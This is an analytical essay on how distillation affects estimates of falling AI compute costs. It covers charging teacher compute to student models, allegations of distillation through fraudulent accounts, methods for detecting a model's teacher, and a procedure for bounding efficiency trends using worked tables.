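Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason for the 3× fall. In his view, developers keep distilling the largest models into small ones, so as the largest models improve, the small ones soon reach scores that used to require a much larger model.

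One reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. Small models get much better when developers first adopt it, but after that, each new small model improves on the last about as much as its teacher improves on the previous teacher. For example, the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash presumably matches that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Distillation adds no further gain unless the method improves.

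Byrnes replied that a 50-billion-parameter student of a newer frontier model should be better than a student of the same size taught by an older one. A 40-billion-parameter student of the newer model might therefore match a 100-billion-parameter student of the older one. The cost of running a model at that level of capability would then have fallen 2.5-fold, and it could fall again with the next teacher. The reader agreed that this could happen, but thought the drop would mostly reflect better training data.

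Byrnes and the objector were largely answering different questions. Byrnes was explaining what it costs to run a small model, which involves a zero charge for the teacher. The objector was separating the benefit of distillation as a technique from the benefit of having a better teacher. To separate them in a cost estimate, the student has to be charged for the teacher, using the average charge if the teacher has other users and the full charge if it doesn't.

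The table uses invented costs to show how much this matters. Suppose the older teacher cost $30 million to train and the newer one $100 million, each has one student, and running costs are proportional to model size at the fictional student's rate. The table leaves out the cost of training the students.

| Cost counted, per million tokens | 100-billion student of the older teacher | 40-billion student of the newer teacher | Change |
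|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $0.63 | $0.25 | 2.5× fall |
| With the teacher, 1,000 trillion tokens served | $0.66 | $0.35 | 1.9× fall |
| With the teacher, 100 trillion tokens served | $0.93 | $1.25 | 35% rise |

Byrnes is right that better teachers can keep lowering running costs after every developer has adopted distillation. But the capacity gap limits this, at least for loss on ordinary text, because a student of fixed size eventually stops gaining from better teachers.

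We can't tell from the price data whether distillation explains *most* of the fall. The data in *The Price of Progress* covers only 19 months, during which prices falling 3× a year would drop about 5.7-fold. A one-time gain of the same size would look just like a steady trend if it spread gradually as more developers took up distillation. The faster fall at high scores fits Byrnes's explanation, but it also fits the spread of mixture-of-experts models.

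#### Why the answer matters for forecasts

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the 3× rate to forecast whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Tadepalli argues that such an explosion requires AI systems to take over more research tasks and to do each task with less compute. For the second requirement, Tadepalli combines the rate for open models on GPQA Diamond with three estimates based on training to get about 2.5× a year.

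The logarithm of this rate is 0.92, and the logarithm of the growth rate of research staff is 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

Because the return is so close to 1, a small correction for teachers could change the result. The forecast holds compute fixed, so developers could keep training larger teachers only by taking compute from something else. If a tenth of the 0.92 came from teachers that needed more training compute, and that part stopped, the return would drop to 0.96. This correction would be much smaller than the uncertainty, since Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

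### Muse Ember and Muse Wonder

Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026 (*Muse Wonder*, Meta, 2026). Muse Ember followed four weeks later. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), a software directory entry, reports that Meta calls Ember the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full.

Ember costs much less to use than Muse Spark 1.3, a model of similar capability. Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and Spark scored 37. At nine input tokens per output token, Spark's standard price averages $1.55 per million tokens, 11 times Ember's $0.14. Some of that difference may come from Meta's pricing rather than the cost of computation, since contributors pay an average of only $0.11 for Spark.

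Meta also reports that Ember scored 35.8 at $0.136 per task, while Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.2 at $0.411. A customer would pay about a third as much per task for Ember, but this doesn't show that Meta used less compute to make or run its model. The two companies may have different margins and may have spent different amounts on teachers.

If Ember served 1,000 trillion tokens, every $100 million of Wonder Full's cost charged to Ember would add $0.10 per million tokens. If Wonder Full cost $1 billion and all of it were charged to Ember, Ember's price plus the teacher charge would be $1.14 per million tokens, and its 11-fold advantage over Spark would shrink to less than 1.4-fold. A full charge would be hard to justify, though, because Wonder Full is also a product. If Ember's training accounted for 1% of Wonder Full's lifetime use, the usage-weighted charge would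 add only one cent per million tokens.

Even the marginal charge is uncertain, because "trained using" could describe several methods. Meta may have trained Ember to match Wonder Full's logits on trillions of tokens, as it did with Glimmer and Spark, or trained it on a much smaller amount of text that Wonder Full generated. Or it may have used Wonder Full only to grade Ember's answers during reinforcement learning.

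## Setting bounds when the teacher is undisclosed or had teachers itself

To charge a student for its teacher's compute, an analyst has to know which model the teacher was, how much compute trained it, and how much text it processed for the student. Developers rarely publish all three. Ho and colleagues could only suggest that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. An analyst can still work out the highest and lowest totals that fit the evidence.

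### Why public records miss teachers

Even very open developers lose track of their models' teachers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system that reads a model's technical reports, web pages and code, then does the same for every model and dataset they mention. Across four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the developers had not known about. For example, part of the training data for the model DR Tulu traces back to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

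Not all of the 1,060 models are teachers, since some filtered data or graded answers. The count also includes only documented models, so a model with few recorded dependencies may have a developer that disclosed little.

An undisclosed teacher can distort an estimate even when researchers try to exclude distilled models. Ho and colleagues kept the smaller Llama 3.1 models because, to their knowledge, Meta had not distilled them. Extra compute seemed to help unusually little in that family, which is why the estimate from it was 20× a year. Undisclosed distillation of the smaller models would produce this pattern, but other differences in training could too, and Ho and colleagues could not explain it.

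Nearly every recent model has also learned from other models by accident, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text. This adds little to the compute charge. Suppose 1% of a model's 15 trillion training tokens came from the fictional 400-billion-parameter teacher, which processes 1,000 trillion tokens over its working life. The usage-weighted share of the teacher's training compute would be 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the fictional 70-billion-parameter model. The marginal charge would be zero, since the text would exist anyway.

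### How much better data came from larger models

Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge's examples include Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text.

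If Millidge is right, how much teacher compute to charge depends on who wrote the better data. Text from a larger model adds teacher compute, but questions and answers written by paid experts do not. No one seems to have measured how much of the data came from each source. Epoch AI is not fully convinced by Millidge's argument, partly because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found fast progress. This is a weak objection, because those studies could exclude only what developers had disclosed.

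Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the project used millions of GPU-hours to produce synthetic data. Olmo 3's 56 days on 1,024 chips come to about 1.4 million GPU-hours. If the synthetic data took 2 million hours on equally fast chips, the marginal charge would be about 2.5 times the zero charge, and Olmo's sixfold saving over Qwen3 would shrink to about 2.4-fold. The correction is probably smaller, because many of those hours were on an older supercomputer with slower chips, and Qwen3's developer used synthetic data too.

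### Allegations about outside teachers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and similar evidence. It gave the number of exchanges but not their length, so the table uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert made that assumption for Moonshot and MiniMax, and the table applies it to all three companies. The table again uses the fictional teacher in place of Claude.

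| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens | Compute to run the teacher (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 1.2 to 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2.7 to 6.8 × 10²² |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 1.0 to 2.6 × 10²³ |

Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even MiniMax's upper figure would add only about 10% to that, so the marginal charge for this kind of distillation is small.

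The effect on capability is harder to judge. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, but that the other two companies collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's exchanges may still have mattered, because at 25,000 tokens each they would contain almost as much text as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. But some of them only asked Claude to grade answers, and those were probably much shorter.

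In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added to the accusations with a joint advisory that named six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too.

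Anthropic also made new accusations that month, against seven developers. One Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens and up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a fairly large model. But the US agencies mention only "billions of tokens" in total, which suggests much shorter exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, the campaign would have used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

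None of these figures shows how much of the text the companies used for training, or how much it helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation's effect is shrinking as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

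### Detecting a teacher from a model's outputs

Researchers have begun to test whether a model's behaviour can reveal its teacher. An early attempt, *Who Taught You That?* (2025), looked for grammatical habits that students pick up from their teachers. Its method identified the right teacher much more often than the 20% expected by chance, but its accuracy was still far from perfect.

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify a suspect model's teacher by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of questions, then measure how much more probable those answers are under the suspect model than under the earlier version. The teacher should be the candidate whose answers show the largest increase. In tests on 19 small student models, this method picked the right teacher from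 four candidates every time.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. To measure false alarms, researchers remove the true teacher from the list and see whether the method names another model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on a method that needs only text. The method counts sequences of three to five parts of speech and checks whether the suspect's counts are unusually close to one candidate's.

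| Test | Distilled students detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, threshold set with the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, threshold set without the student's teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

With only 19 students, zero false alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, report detecting every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but they tested only one teacher and one type of small student. Their method also requires training extra models for comparison, some distilled from the suspected teacher and some not.

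The methods also work on some released models. Rawat and colleagues detected six of seven public models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with no false alarms. Jang and colleagues correctly traced 12 models to R1 even after other developers had trained them further.

Closed teachers are a bigger problem. Among the 19 small students, all six that Rawat and colleagues missed had learned from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, their method never identified R1 as the teacher. Customers can't see the reasoning of many closed models, so the method may fail on the teachers that developers are most often accused of copying.

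Results for models with unknown teachers are therefore tentative. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from R1, and that R1 learned from either OpenAI's o1 or an earlier version of QwQ. They treat this as preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another. Epoch AI describes a simpler method that compares the words and phrases different models overuse. This comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this result.

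Detecting a teacher also doesn't show how much compute to charge. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 of its answers, so a positive result could come from tens of thousands of tokens or from trillions. A negative result shows even less, since Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not prove there wasn't one.

### Teachers that had teachers

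A teacher may have had a teacher of its own, which had another, and so on. If each model in the chain took *q* times as much compute to train as its teacher, and the student is charged in full for all of them, the total for the teachers is

*T* × (1 + 1/*q* + 1/*q*² + …) = *T* × *q* / (*q* − 1).

The earlier teachers therefore add *T* / (*q* − 1). If compute grows fourfold each generation (*q* = 4), they add only a third of *T*. For the fictional teacher, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on top of its own 3.6 × 10²⁵.

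This reassuring result depends on steady growth and on each model having only one teacher. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Chain | Compute added, as a multiple of the last teacher's training |
|---|---|
| Fourfold growth, one teacher each | 0.33 |
| The same, including the compute for logits | 0.56 |
| Twofold growth, one teacher each | 1 |
| Fourfold growth, two separate teachers each | 1 |
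| Eight earlier teachers, all the same size | 8 |
| A small last teacher that learned from a large model | 13 |

The second row covers the case where parameters and training tokens both double each generation and every model is trained to match its teacher's logits on every token. Running a teacher half the model's size takes a sixth as much compute as training the model, so including it raises each generation's compute by a sixth. In the fourth row, the number of teachers doubles with each step back while the compute for each falls fourfold. With four teachers per model, each earlier generation would add as much compute as the one after it, and the total would grow without limit unless the models shared some of their teachers.

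The case in the last row may be common. Lambert reports that the strongest models are often not the best teachers, and that developers sometimes do better with a smaller one. Suppose the student learned from a model that took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that model had learned from the fictional 400-billion-parameter teacher. Counting only the immediate teacher would leave out 93% of the two teachers' combined training compute.

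Chains of teachers matter much less under the average charge, because each student is charged only a fraction of its teacher's total. With *n* students per teacher, the last teacher's total is *T* / (1 − 1/(*nq*)). With ten students per teacher and fourfold growth, earlier teachers account for less than 3% of that total. The marginal charge normally excludes earlier teachers.

Some teacher chains loop, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so the analyst should list every training run behind the student and count each one once.

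### A procedure for setting bounds

An analyst with incomplete records can estimate a trend in five steps.

1. Label each model "distilled", "not distilled" or "unknown". A full description of the training data can justify "not distilled", but silence or a negative detection test can't.
2. Calculate every model's total at the zero charge.
3. Calculate the highest total that the evidence and the question allow. For an unknown model, assume the most compute-intensive distillation its developer could have used at the time. Outsiders usually can't get full logits through an API, but a developer with its own large model can.
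4. Under each charge, keep only the models that reached the capability with less compute than any before them, and fit a line.
5. Report both rates, along with the number of students assumed.

The next table applies this to five invented models with equal scores. Model A is the fictional 70-billion-parameter model, and model C is the fictional student. The analyst assumes that any teacher was the fictional 400-billion-parameter model, with 50 students. Model B's developer had only API access, and model E's developer had a large model of its own.

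| Model | Months after A | Label | Own training (FLOP) | Teacher outputs assumed | Highest total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Not distilled | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | None | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 6 | Unknown | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion tokens of text | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 12 | Distilled | 9.6 × 10²² | Logits on 2 trillion tokens | 2.42 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 18 | Not distilled | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | None | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
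| E | 24 | Unknown | 4.8 × 10²² | Logits on 1 trillion tokens | 1.57 × 10²⁴ |

Fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms gives these rates:

| Charge | Models on the curve | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A, B, C, E | 14× | 3.1 months |
| Marginal | A, B, C, E | 2.8× | 8.1 months |
| Average, 50 students | All five | 2.1× | 11.4 months |
| Average, 10 students | A, C, D | 2.0× | 12.2 months |

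The analyst would report a fall of 14× a year at the zero charge and 2.1× a year at the average charge, assuming 50 students. Assuming 10 students hardly changes the second figure, because model D had no teacher and keeps the curve low whatever the others are charged. This makes undistilled models especially valuable in this kind of dataset.

Charging every unknown model does not always give the lowest rate, because adding compute to an early model raises the start of the trend line and makes progress look faster. The analyst should therefore also test charging some unknown models but not others. In this example, the slowest trend comes from charging E but not B, which gives 2.0× a year with 50 students, while charging B but not E gives 8.4×. Finding out how E was trained would narrow the range far more than investigating B.

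### Common errors

Charging teacher compute only to later models can hide real progress. Suppose two models released two years apart were both trained to match the logits of teachers 50 times their size, and the later model's recorded compute was one-ninth of the earlier model's. Each model's marginal total is 17.7 times its recorded compute, so the true fall is also ninefold. An analyst who knew about only the later teacher would conclude that the compute needed had roughly doubled.

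If a student began as a pruned copy of its teacher, the student's entry in Epoch's database probably already includes the teacher's training compute, so adding a full charge for the teacher would count that compute twice.

In the example with 10 students per teacher, choosing the models before adding the teacher compute would leave D off the curve and give a fall of 1.25× a year instead of 2.0×.

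Treating "unknown" as "not distilled" can distort the estimate more than any of these. If model E did have a teacher, charging it none of the teacher's compute would raise the estimate with 50 students from 2.1× to 8.4× a year.
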